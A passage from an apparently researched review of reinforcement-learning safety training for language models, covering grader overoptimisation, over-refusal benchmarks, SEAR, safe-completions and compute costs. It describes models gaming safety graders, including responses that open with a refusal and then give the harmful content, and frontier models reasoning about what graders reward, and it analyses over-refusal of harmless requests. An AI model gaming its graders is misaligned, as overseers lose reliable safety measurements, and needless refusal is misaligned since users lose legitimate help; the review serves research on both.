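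*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the problem doesn't require a separate reward model. It fitted the same curve to results from methods that learn directly from preference pairs, such as DPO.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data lets a policy move safely. In a simplified model of the problem, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most:

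σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise the bound and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data raises the logarithm by only about 2.3, so a developer needs far more data to justify a slightly larger K. Results from experiments with a 70B gold model and proxies of up to 4B parameters closely fitted the predicted form, although the experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of using reinforcement learning.

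### Harm that the grader misses

These studies concern general quality, where a proxy can err in many ways. A safety grader's most important errors are the harmful responses it passes. Suppose 30% of a model's responses are harmful and the grader misses a tenth of those, so the harmful responses it catches make up 27% of all responses and the ones it misses make up 3%. If training cuts the caught share to 1% and leaves the missed share unchanged, the grader will report a rate of 1% when the true rate is 4%. It now misses three-quarters of the remaining harmful responses, though the grader hasn't changed.

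*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful test responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. The researchers then used Jev to train two chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, neither of which writes a reasoning trace. They used a separate guard model, Qwen3Guard, to search the rollouts for harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed.

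When the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm, this missed harm fell in all 11 runs. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. In most runs, the harm that Jev caught fell faster, so missed harm made up a growing share of the remaining harm, as in the example.

Rounding Jev's probability to a reward of 0 or 1 had a worse effect. Missed harm rose by 1.5 percentage points in one Llama run and 1.7 in the other. A response that Jev scores as 49% likely to be harmful earns a full point under the rounded reward but 0.51 under the original one, so rounding removes any reward for lowering that probability further. The attack success rate on HarmBench still fell from 28.7% before training to about 16.5%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have seen an improvement. The rise in missed harm was significant only on medical and mental-health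 prompts, and there was no significant change on those when a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded the responses.

Lee and colleagues also trained the Llama model with WildGuard, an open guard model, as the grader. In one of the two runs, missed harm, as measured by gpt-oss-120b, rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses that caused the rise opened with a refusal and then gave the user the requested content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

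*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides a likely explanation. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data are labeled "unharmful", so the guard can learn to treat the wording of a refusal as proof of safety. When the team added "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of otherwise unchanged harmful responses, WildGuard switched its verdict to harmless on 38% of them. It had originally detected only 67%, so the added sentence reversed more than half of its detections. Unrelated or neutral sentences changed under 1% of the verdicts. Guards trained on Aegis2, which has more varied safe responses, were much less vulnerable, switching on about 5%.

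The amount of missed harm in the Jev experiments is uncertain. Two people reviewed 200 rollouts from late in training. Among the responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, only 13.3% were harmful according to the final human label. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, so many of these responses are probably borderline.

More capable models may be able to infer a grader's weaknesses instead of finding them by chance. OpenAI describes "reward-seeking", in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without being specially prompted to. OpenAI's description covers graders of all kinds, so it isn't direct evidence that these models exploit safety graders.

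### Remedies and their weaknesses

TARS uses separate rewards, so a model can't earn a high average reward by refusing every prompt, as long as the prompts are labeled correctly. This doesn't settle how to combine several rewards for the same response.

Adding several rewards together can favour whichever is easiest to earn. Suppose that on a borderline prompt a refusal always earns one point for safety, while a full answer earns the safety point 30% of the time and a helpfulness point 60% of the time. Refusal averages 1.0 and the full answer 0.9, so training favours refusal. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this result in a simplified setting and demonstrate it in mathematics and programming. When they added a reward for brevity to one for correctness, Qwen3-4B learned to give short guesses. It solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts,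 compared with 58.1% when brevity earned a reward only if the answer was correct.

That fix, called gating, is harder to apply to safety. If helpfulness counts only when a response is safe, a refusal still earns the safety point. If safety counts only when a response is helpful, the model gets nothing for refusing a request it should refuse. Which reward should take priority depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues didn't test their method on safety.

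A penalty for refusal can work alongside a helpfulness score, as the hybrid reward in the Qwen3Guard experiment shows, but a penalty alone can produce poor answers that merely avoid refusing. In the main Jev experiments, models initially earned a reward on harmless prompts just for not refusing, and the trained Llama models beat the originals in only 23% and 34% of comparisons on ordinary instructions. Adding a helpfulness score raised these win rates to 59% and 53%. The Qwen models improved from below 20% to about 45%, but still lost to the originals more often than not.

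OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) drops the distinction between refusing and complying. Its reward penalises unsafe content according to severity and gives credit for helping directly or indirectly, for example by suggesting a safer alternative. OpenAI reports that this made GPT-5 safer than o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and that the remaining failures were less severe. The grader must judge how serious the harm is and how useful the alternative is, so it can be wrong in more ways than a grader that only checks for refusals.

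A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, the guard model Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If its errors were independent of Jev's, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about 3. Human reviewers found 10 harmful responses among those Jev had confidently passed, and two stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of them.

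Developers may save money by sending a second judge only the cases where the first is uncertain, but the second judge then can't catch harmful responses that the first confidently passes. When Lee and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini as the second judge, the Llama models refused more borderline requests without becoming clearly safer.

**Rubrics for each prompt.** A rubric lists what a good response to a particular request should contain, so the grader no longer gives a generic apology full marks. The prompt-specific notes in *SAVeR²* brought GPT-4o's scores closer to human ones. But the model being trained can satisfy the listed items superficially, as the models did with the keyword check for visual evidence. If another model writes the rubric and leaves out a risk, the grader may overlook that risk every time the prompt appears.

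**A penalty for moving away from the starting model** limits how much the policy can change, and so how far it can exploit the grader. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor measure of exploitation, because a small divergence can produce a large change in behaviour. If a model already refuses a prompt 20% of the time, making it always refuse requires a KL divergence of only log 5, or about 1.6, which is roughly the divergence from picking the best of a dozen sampled responses. A KL penalty weak enough to allow useful learning may therefore also allow blanket refusal.

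### Why the training grader shouldn't be the judge

If developers test a model with the grader they used to train it, the test repeats the grader's mistakes, so the score can improve even if the model has only become better at exploiting them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies and describes this as a general measurement problem, where rewards and safety scores improve while the properties they stand for remain uncertain.

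For this reason, the Qwen3Guard team did not use its own guard when testing safety. Some recipes for safer reasoning separate training and evaluation judges less completely. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* and Zhang and colleagues each reuse a training judge for one of their main measures of the reasoning trace.

A different grader is better but may share the first one's blind spots, as Jev and the open guards do. Lee and colleagues recommend tracking missed harm with two reference judges and having people check a sample. They also recommend repeating the offline tests whenever a commercial judge changes, which costs only 14 US cents for 4,324 responses. When they repeated the tests on a new version of Jev, it confidently passed 29 harmful responses, compared with 30 before.

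## What happens to refusals of harmless requests?

On-policy reinforcement learning can make a model refuse harmless requests less often or more often, depending on which harmless prompts the training includes, how the reward treats a refusal, and how readily the model refused at the start of training. The measured result also depends on the benchmark, because a model can answer nearly every harmless prompt in one and refuse most of those in another.

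### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers give a model harmless prompts that look dangerous and count how many it refuses. XSTest has 250 hand-written prompts that experts checked. OR-Bench-hard has 1,319 machine-written prompts that are difficult even for strong models. Fortress mainly contains expert-written attacks about weapons, terrorism and crime, but it also has harmless prompts on similar subjects.

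The refusal rate on harmless prompts does not measure calibration by itself, because a model that never refuses gets a perfect score. When Guan and colleagues compared o1 with other companies' models, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the best XSTest score, 0.94 against 0.93 for o1. But Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.05 on the jailbreak test where o1 scored 0.88.

Even refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts may not show whether a model has become better at telling them apart. If a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold, lowering the threshold makes it refuse more requests of both kinds without improving its ability to distinguish them. To detect a real improvement, researchers need to compare models that are equally safe, or train several versions that balance refusal and compliance differently, as Kim and colleagues did for TARS.

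### Difficult prompts and different judges

Ri and colleagues tested the same four models on several sets of harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage that each model refused.

| Model | XSTest | CoCoNot | FalseReject | OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 3.9 | 0.6 | 16.5 | 23.8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 11.1 | 1.5 | 43.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.9 | 3.0 | 42.9 | 58.1 |

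GPT-OSS-20B's problem with refusing harmless requests looks minor on XSTest, but the model refuses more than half of the prompts in OR-Bench-hard. It also seems to refuse less often than Phi-4-Reasoning on XSTest, though that difference is within the margin of error, and more often on OR-Bench-hard. Some refusals on the harder sets may be defensible, because language models wrote and checked the OR-Bench prompts, and a developer's policy might not allow an answer to every one.

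Which responses count as refusals also depends on the judge. Some studies search for phrases such as "I cannot", which can miss an evasive answer or wrongly flag a helpful one that begins with an apology. Ri and colleagues average the verdicts of four guard models. Kim and Kumar use the evaluator from the StrongREJECT benchmark.

The choice of judge may matter little for clear cases. Qwen3-8B answered 98.8% of XSTest in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 98.9% in Ri and colleagues' tests. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* uses a "helpfulness score" from gpt-oss-safeguard, which is harder to compare with other papers' results. This score probably penalises more than refusals, because DS-Qwen3-8B starts at about 67 on both XSTest and OR-Bench-hard, whereas every model in Ri and colleagues' tests refused at least four times as often on OR-Bench-hard as on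 XSTest.

### Before and after training

The next table compares each trained model with its own starting model. The numbers are percentages of harmless prompts answered, except in the SARA rows, which give helpfulness scores. Higher numbers mean fewer needless refusals. STAR-1 and SafeChain are imitation datasets, and DAPO and RECAP are reinforcement learning baselines. The RAPO rows pool OR-Bench-hard, FalseReject and CoCoNot.

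| RL method and test | Starting model | Before | STAR-1 | SafeChain | DAPO | RECAP | Method at left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ReSET, XSTest | DS-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 73.6 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Self-ReSET, XSTest | DS-Llama-8B | 96.4 | 85.2 | 100.0 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| Self-ReSET, XSTest | Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 87.6 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 96.4 |
| SARA, OR-Bench-hard | DS-Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 49.9 | 83.2 | – | 67.0 | 91.2 |
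| SARA, OR-Bench-hard | DS-Qwen2-14B | 97.8 | 90.2 | 69.3 | – | 99.6 | 96.8 |
| SARA, Fortress | DS-Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 93.2 | 98.0 | – | 92.0 | 97.0 |
| SARA, Fortress | DS-Qwen2-14B | 99.6 | 98.8 | 86.2 | – | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| SARA, XSTest | DS-Qwen3-8B | 66.5 | 60.9 | 72.7 | – | 76.0 | 88.0 |
| SARA, XSTest | DS-Qwen2-14B | 92.7 | 87.3 | 64.0 | – | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| RAPO, pooled tests | Qwen3-8B | 94.0 | 54.5 | – | – | – | 65.0 |
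| RAPO, pooled tests | Olmo-3-7B-Think | 78.8 | 50.2 | – | – | – | 50.1 |
| RAPO, pooled tests | Phi-4-Reasoning | 61.5 | 54.7 | – | – | – | 46.6 |
| RAPO, pooled tests | GPT-OSS-20B | 55.1 | 85.2 | – | – | – | 32.5 |
| AlphaAlign, CoCoNot | Qwen 3B | 88.9 | – | – | – | – | 91.3 |
| AlphaAlign, CoCoNot | Llama 3B | 88.9 | – | – | – | – | 91.3 |
| AlphaAlign, CoCoNot | Qwen 7B | 96.3 | – | – | – | – | 93.1 |

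STAR-1 made models refuse more harmless requests in 12 of its 13 comparisons. The reinforcement learning methods had 9 improvements and 7 declines in the last column. Some of these changes are tiny. Self-ReSET lowered Qwen3-8B's XSTest score from 98.8% to 96.4%, which means the model refused about 9 of the 250 prompts instead of about 3. By comparison, STAR-1 raised DS-Qwen-7B's refusals from 22 to about 66.

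SafeChain brought DS-Llama-8B to 100% on XSTest, but the same model answered safely only 50.1% of the time on plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench. Scores on harmless requests therefore need to be read alongside a safety score. Self-ReSET reached 98.4% on both tests, which is much better evidence of calibration.

### Deliberative alignment's two answers

OpenAI's results for o1 are not in the table because the paper compares o1 with GPT-4o, which isn't o1's starting model. Guan and colleagues used XSTest and two other tests. One contains requests to translate, analyse or otherwise transform text that the model would not be allowed to write from scratch. The other is an internal set of requests that OpenAI's policy allows. The scores are the fraction of requests that each model did not wrongly refuse.

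| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.88 | 0.976 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Transforming the user's text | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Requests that policy allows | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The largest gain is on transformations, where the right answer depends on a specific exception in the policy, so a model that has learned the policy's text has an advantage. o1 was the first version trained with the safety judge's reward. Its XSTest score was almost 5 points lower than o1-preview's, and its transformation score was 17 points higher. Other changes between the two models could explain either difference.

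Guan and colleagues base their claim that deliberative alignment reduces over-refusal on a comparison of o1 with a different model. Their ablation on the reduced o1-mini is a better test of what safety training does because it is the paper's one controlled comparison, and in it safety training increased over-refusal. They limit this finding to "this specific ablation setup", and o1's full training may have avoided the problem.

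### Why refusals spread to harmless prompts

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation based on how training on one prompt affects another. Suppose a model trains on a refusal y of a harmful prompt x. For another prompt x′, the change in the probability of the same refusal is roughly:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similarly the model's outputs on prompts x and x′ respond to changes in its parameters. If K is large, a training step that makes the model refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′.

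The team measured the similarity, K, among 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that looked harmful and 25 ordinary ones. The harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes remained highly similar throughout safety training, so refusals of both rose together. In a 1.5B model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training.

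Lu and colleagues then added a stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes. With this stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of OR-Bench prompts after safety training instead of 34%, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. Adding the lookalikes to the safety training data instead raised the answer rate only to 53%. These results support the explanation, although the experiments covered imitation in models that don't write traces.

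Reinforcement learning should also spread refusals to harmless prompts, because it changes the parameters to make refusals of harmful prompts more likely. GRPO could limit this spread in two ways. It stops updating the model on a harmful prompt once every rollout for that prompt is safe, whereas imitation keeps raising the probability of the example refusals. It also makes refusals of a harmless prompt less likely when some rollouts help and others refuse.

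### What decides the direction

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, all three reinforcement learning methods raised the XSTest score of DS-Qwen-7B, which started lowest, and lowered that of Qwen3-8B, which started highest at 98.8%. A score that high has more room to fall than to rise, but the way GRPO compares rollouts may also contribute. If a model refuses each harmless training prompt 1.2% of the time, about 82% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no refusal, so they do not push the model towards helping. At a refusal rate of 8.8%, only about 23% of groups contain none. A model that rarely refuses therefore gets little training that would stop refusals from spreading from harmful prompts to harmless ones.

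Imitation seems to pull models towards the refusal habits in the examples, so its effect would depend on the starting model in a different way. Before training on STAR-1, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning refused 6%, 21% and 39% of Ri and colleagues' harmless prompts, respectively. Afterwards, all three refused between 45% and 50%. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with refusals falling from 45% to 15%.

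Training on harmful prompts alone tends to make a model refuse everything, so every reinforcement learning recipe in the table includes harmless prompts too. SARA's 1,000 harmless prompts come from FalseReject, a dataset built to provoke needless refusals, which probably helps to explain its 24-point gain on OR-Bench-hard with DS-Qwen3-8B. The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because RECAP trained on the same ones and its score barely changed. RAPO also drew half of its reinforcement learning prompts from a harmless set, yet refusals rose by 15 to 29 points on all four models, so an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts is not enough to prevent needless refusals.

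Self-ReSET's reward is either 0 or 1, so the model has no incentive to answer a harmless prompt fully instead of thinly. SARA scores refusal from 0 to 10, so a response that hedges less earns more even if none of the rollouts refuses outright. The general reward model in TARS also gives credit for quality. No study in the table varies only the reward for answering harmless prompts, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the prompts.

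### The trade-off in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*

Ri and colleagues tested nine defences on four models and found none that clearly reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals. The harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak and Fortress. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that the models answered, for comparison with the results on harmless prompts in the RAPO rows above.

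| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 26.5 |
| Safety reminder | 68.2 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 22.5 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 71.7 |
| RAPO | 34.7 | 17.7 | 55.4 | 44.0 |

The safety reminder is a defence called SafePath, which involves no training and starts the reasoning trace with "Let's think about safety first". It more than halved Olmo's harmful answers but raised needless refusals from 21% to 49%. A single sentence can't have taught the model much about which requests are dangerous, so it seems to have lowered the model's threshold for refusing.

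RAPO, the only one of the nine methods that uses GRPO, reduced harmful answers by more than 50 points on Qwen3-8B and Olmo but increased needless refusals by 29 points. It increased both on Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, possibly in part because the researchers had to adapt the recipe to those models' trace formats.

Ri and colleagues conclude that existing training doesn't improve the trade-off, but their test is strict. Under RAPO, the average of the two error rates fell from 46% to 35% for Qwen3-8B and from 46% to 34% for Olmo. Better judgement could produce such a drop, but so could a lower threshold for refusing in a model that had refused too little, since the first extra refusals may fall mostly on harmful requests. One trained version of each model isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

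Longer reasoning didn't remove the trade-off either. When the researchers varied how much of its reasoning trace a model could use, more reasoning generally made three of the models more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, while it made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both.

### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

Kim and Kumar's June 2026 method, SEAR, takes an approach almost opposite to SARA's. It rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its trace and then giving a safe answer. They draw on mathematics, where a model can pursue a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover. They believe a model that avoids every dangerous thought may refuse an ambiguous request without considering its harmless meaning.

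For a harmful prompt, the two rewards are:

r_h = min(m(z), 0.3) for the trace

r_s = 1 − m(y) for the answer

Here m is a moderation classifier's highest harm score, z is the trace and y is the answer. Because of the cap, raising a trace's harm score above 0.3 adds no reward. For a harmless prompt, the reward is the average of a general reward model's score and GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether the model refused.

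The first attempt added r_h and r_s and applied the total to every token. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful. This harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. The team next removed rollouts whose answers already had the highest safety score, so that training would not continue to favour harmful reasoning alone. The reasoning then became less harmful, because training now mostly rewarded safe answers, which usually follow safe reasoning in the starting model.

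The version that worked gives each part of the rollout its own advantage. GRPO normalises r_h across the group and applies it only to the trace tokens, and does the same with r_s for the answer tokens. If a rollout has a more harmful trace and a safer answer than the rest of its group, both parts get a positive advantage. A high score on one reward can't make up for a low score on the other. Updates use only rollouts with a nonzero answer advantage.

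Kim and Kumar trained a 1.5B model this way, starting from the TARS model after its SFT stage. Half of the prompts were harmful, and a tenth of the harmless ones came from OR-Bench. Because competing rewards can make training unstable, they averaged the weights of four runs. They did the same for the baselines, which used the same prompts and reward models.

They measured safety S as the average success against two jailbreak methods, and compliance C as the average share of answers that weren't refusals on XSTest, Fortress and FalseReject. They combined the two as √((S² + C²)/2).

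| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only, 1.5B | 0.892 |
| Trace and answer rewards combined for all tokens, 1.5B | 0.910 |
| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.930 |
| TARS, 7B | 0.909 |

The comparison with answer-only training is fair, and SEAR's lead over a much larger TARS model is impressive, but the combined score is a poor measure of balance. A model that refuses everything has S = 1 and C = 0 and scores 0.707, more than a model with 0.7 on both. The harmonic mean, which the SARA paper uses for its overall score, would give the first model zero. Kim and Kumar plot S and C separately but report only the combined score as a number, so we know how much over-refusal improved less precisely than the headline score implies.

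SEAR also recovered better from bad openings. On prefilled prompts from the ClearHarm benchmark, its answers averaged a safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for answer-only training and 0.752 for the much larger Qwen3-32B. On Fortress, the scores were 0.815, 0.769 and 0.659. Training a model to imitate traces that explore harm and then turn back gave a worse overall trade-off than SEAR, with the same prompts and starting model.

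It is less clear that harmful exploration helps the model understand ambiguous requests. The traces stayed on topic, but that doesn't show that they improved the model's decisions. The reward for exploration also applies only to harmful prompts, so any benefit on harmless prompts has to carry over from the harmful ones.

SEAR can also produce harmful content in the model's reasoning traces. In one example, the model plans a blackmail scheme in detail, including the threats, before it refuses. SEAR would therefore be better suited to a company that keeps traces private than to a developer that releases its model's weights. Even with private traces, a monitor that checks them for harmful intentions would probably raise many false alarms.

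### Grading the output instead of the decision

In OpenAI's 2024 policies, a safe completion was a style of response for sensitive subjects such as self-harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* made it the general aim of training. Conventional refusal training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable, then comply fully or refuse. That works badly for dual-use subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general explanation may be safe but detailed instructions may not be, and the user's intentions are often unclear.

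Safe-completion training grades the model's response on safety and helpfulness, so a partial or indirect answer can receive a higher reward than a refusal.

Suppose a reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, and a user asks how attackers break into a certain kind of router. Working attack code might score 0.1 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for the same reward. An explanation of the general weakness and how to fix it might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. Training on this reward would therefore favor the explanation, which a choice between refusing and complying would leave out.

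OpenAI built the method into GPT-5 and compared that model with o3. It also ran controlled experiments, which are more informative because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. OpenAI reports that both comparisons showed safer responses, less severe failures, and more helpful answers.

Safe completions make a simple count of refusals less useful. The explanation of the router's weakness refuses part of the request and answers the rest, so one judge could call it a refusal and another could call it compliance. One of Kim and Kumar's grading prompts scores such a response 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, for a partial refusal. To measure whether safe completions reduce over-refusal, a judge must therefore assess how much of the user's legitimate need the response meets.

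## What does it cost in compute and reasoning ability, and are there cheaper substitutes?

Most of the compute in on-policy reinforcement learning goes into generating and processing rollouts. As the model gets safer, fewer rollouts contain a failure to learn from, so finding each failure takes more compute. The loss of reasoning ability is usually small, and often smaller than the loss from imitating another model. Substitutes that use less compute also train a model on its own text. One of these, ThinkSafe, beat GRPO on safety with a very small model but did worse on three larger ones.

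### Where the compute goes

The amount of text a model writes during training is roughly:

tokens = prompts × passes × rollouts per prompt × average length

TARS uses 48,000 rollouts, or about 38 million tokens if a trace and answer together average 800 tokens. RECAP uses 80,000 rollouts in a single pass over 5,000 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt. The DAPO baseline in the Self-ReSET experiments uses 288,000 in six passes over 3,000 prompts, also with 16 rollouts per prompt in each pass.

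Each token passes through several models. By a common approximation, a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process or generate a token and 6N to train on one. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters therefore needs about 3 billion operations to generate a token and 9 billion to train on it. If the recipe has a drift penalty, running a frozen reference copy adds another 3 billion. A guard model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion for each token it processes, so grading a small policy's output can take more arithmetic than running the policy.

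Generation takes more of the time than you would expect from these figures, because the policy has to write its tokens one after another, while the guard and the update can process all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel. A batch usually also has to wait for its longest trace to finish. A judge that reasons before it gives a score adds more generation.

SFT on a fixed dataset requires no generation or grading during training. Someone still has to generate the examples, often with a much larger model, but many developers can then reuse them.

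Training small models this way takes a modest amount of compute. Kim and colleagues trained the 1.5B TARS model in 5 to 10 hours on four A6000 GPUs, or 20 to 40 GPU-hours. There are no comparable figures for the largest models. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed how many prompts or how much compute deliberative alignment uses.

### Why lessons cost more as a model gets safer

GRPO learns from a group of rollouts only if they earn different rewards. If 1% of rollouts fail, the chance that a group of 8 contains a failure is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. The model therefore generates about 104 rollouts for each group it can learn from.

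| Failure rate | Groups of 8 with mixed rewards | Rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 10 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,004 |

Larger groups don't solve this, because the model still has to generate 100 rollouts, on average, to produce one failure. With 64 rollouts per group and a 1% failure rate, 47% of groups are mixed, but getting one mixed group takes about 135 rollouts on average.

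*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which replaces unanimous groups with mixed ones. At a 1% failure rate, filling a batch with 64 mixed groups of 8 takes about 6,600 rollouts instead of 512. Unanimous groups stay out of the update, but the developer must still generate and grade them. Continuous rewards complicate the rule, because two safe answers rarely get exactly the same score. Peng and colleagues therefore discard a prompt in RECAP if every rollout scores zero or every rollout scores above a set threshold.

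Looking for failures where they are common takes less compute. Suppose a model fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. Its average failure rate is 1%, but more than 99% of groups from the difficult prompts are mixed, containing both failures and successes. Attacking the model to find such prompts, as TARS does, can greatly reduce the number of responses that must be generated. RECAP's bad openings make failures more common, and Self-ReSET's replay buffer lets the model practise again from points where it has already failed. However, someone has to run the attacks, write the openings or label the traces.

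### Costs after training

Training happens once, but a change in response length affects every later request. If safety training added 100 tokens to each response, the extra tokens would exceed TARS's 38 million training tokens after about 380,000 responses. A company with millions of users could reach that number quickly.

The published recipes don't consistently lengthen responses. Peng and colleagues report that RECAP uses about as many tokens as ordinary reinforcement learning, and models trained with TARS write more for some kinds of request than others. Refusing can also take fewer tokens than answering. In the ThinkSafe data, which Qwen3 and DeepSeek-derived models generated, responses to harmful prompts were consistently shorter than responses to harmless ones.

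Training can also reduce the compute needed at inference, since a model that has learned OpenAI's policies doesn't need to process thousands of tokens of rules with every request.

### The safety tax

The work on reasoning ability responds to two problems reported in 2025. Li and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning tended to be less safe, as Lee and colleagues recount. Huang and colleagues found that restoring safety reduced reasoning ability, a loss they named the safety tax. One of their methods, DirectRefusal, trains a model on refusals with a fixed, perfunctory trace in place of real reasoning.

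Lee and colleagues measured how much reasoning ability models lose under several kinds of imitation training. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on GSM8K and MATH500 (mathematics problems), AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) and GPQA (science questions). ThinkSafe is their own method.

| Model | Before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | 40.6 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 44.0 |
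| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | 64.0 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 74.3 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.6 | 81.8 | 79.1 | – | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 82.4 | 79.8 | – | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-derived 1.5B | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-derived 7B | 69.2 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-derived 8B | 67.7 | 62.9 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 67.6 |

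Safety training can reduce reasoning ability, but the effect is inconsistent. SafeChain lowered several models' scores by 3 to 5 points, yet every method raised the score of Qwen3-8B. Part of that rise may reflect answer format instead of better reasoning, because the model's GPQA score jumped from 51% to between 58% and 61% with every method. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by more than 3 points.

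*Beyond SFT* found a similar pattern on its DeepSeek-derived 7B model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on STAR-1 largely preserved accuracy on AIME but noticeably lowered it on GPQA, and SFT on SafeChain or R2D-R1 left reasoning scores far below the original model's. Reinforcement learning improved safety and slightly raised accuracy on AIME 2024. *Beyond SFT* attributes the losses from SFT to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities.

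RECAP also preserved mathematical ability. It beat both SFT and DAPO on MATH and GSM8K and held its accuracy on AIME 2024. However, 3,000 of its 5,000 training prompts were mathematics problems. Peng and colleagues gave the SFT and DAPO baselines the same data, so the comparison between methods is fair, but it doesn't show how safety training alone would affect mathematical ability.

A model can also develop a serious problem while its reasoning scores stay good. The Qwen3Guard team's model, for example, kept its mathematics score but refused many harmless requests.

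### ThinkSafe and the smallest necessary change

ThinkSafe avoids repeated generation by having the model generate all its training data before training starts. During generation, the prompt includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Training omits this instruction and uses only the responses that pass a safety filter.

Lee and colleagues justify this with an argument about the least a model has to change to become safe. Let p be the model's original distribution over responses to a prompt, and α the probability that a response passes the safety filter. Let p⁺ be the distribution of the model's own responses that pass. For any distribution r that contains only passing responses:

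KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

KL divergence measures how far r is from p. The first term on the right is the same for every safe target, and the second is zero only when r equals p⁺. The closest safe target is therefore p⁺, the model's own behaviour with the unsafe responses removed. Mathematicians call p⁺ the projection of p onto the set of safe distributions.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 50% of the time, a detailed refusal 40% and a brief refusal 10%. Removing the harmful answers leaves 80% detailed and 20% brief refusals, and the divergence from the original model is log 2, or 0.69. A teacher that always refuses briefly is just as safe, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.30. The extra 1.61 comes from changing the style of the refusals, which wasn't necessary for safety.

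In theory, ThinkSafe has the same ideal target as reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 and a very weak KL penalty, but it is meant to reach that target by imitation instead of trial and error.

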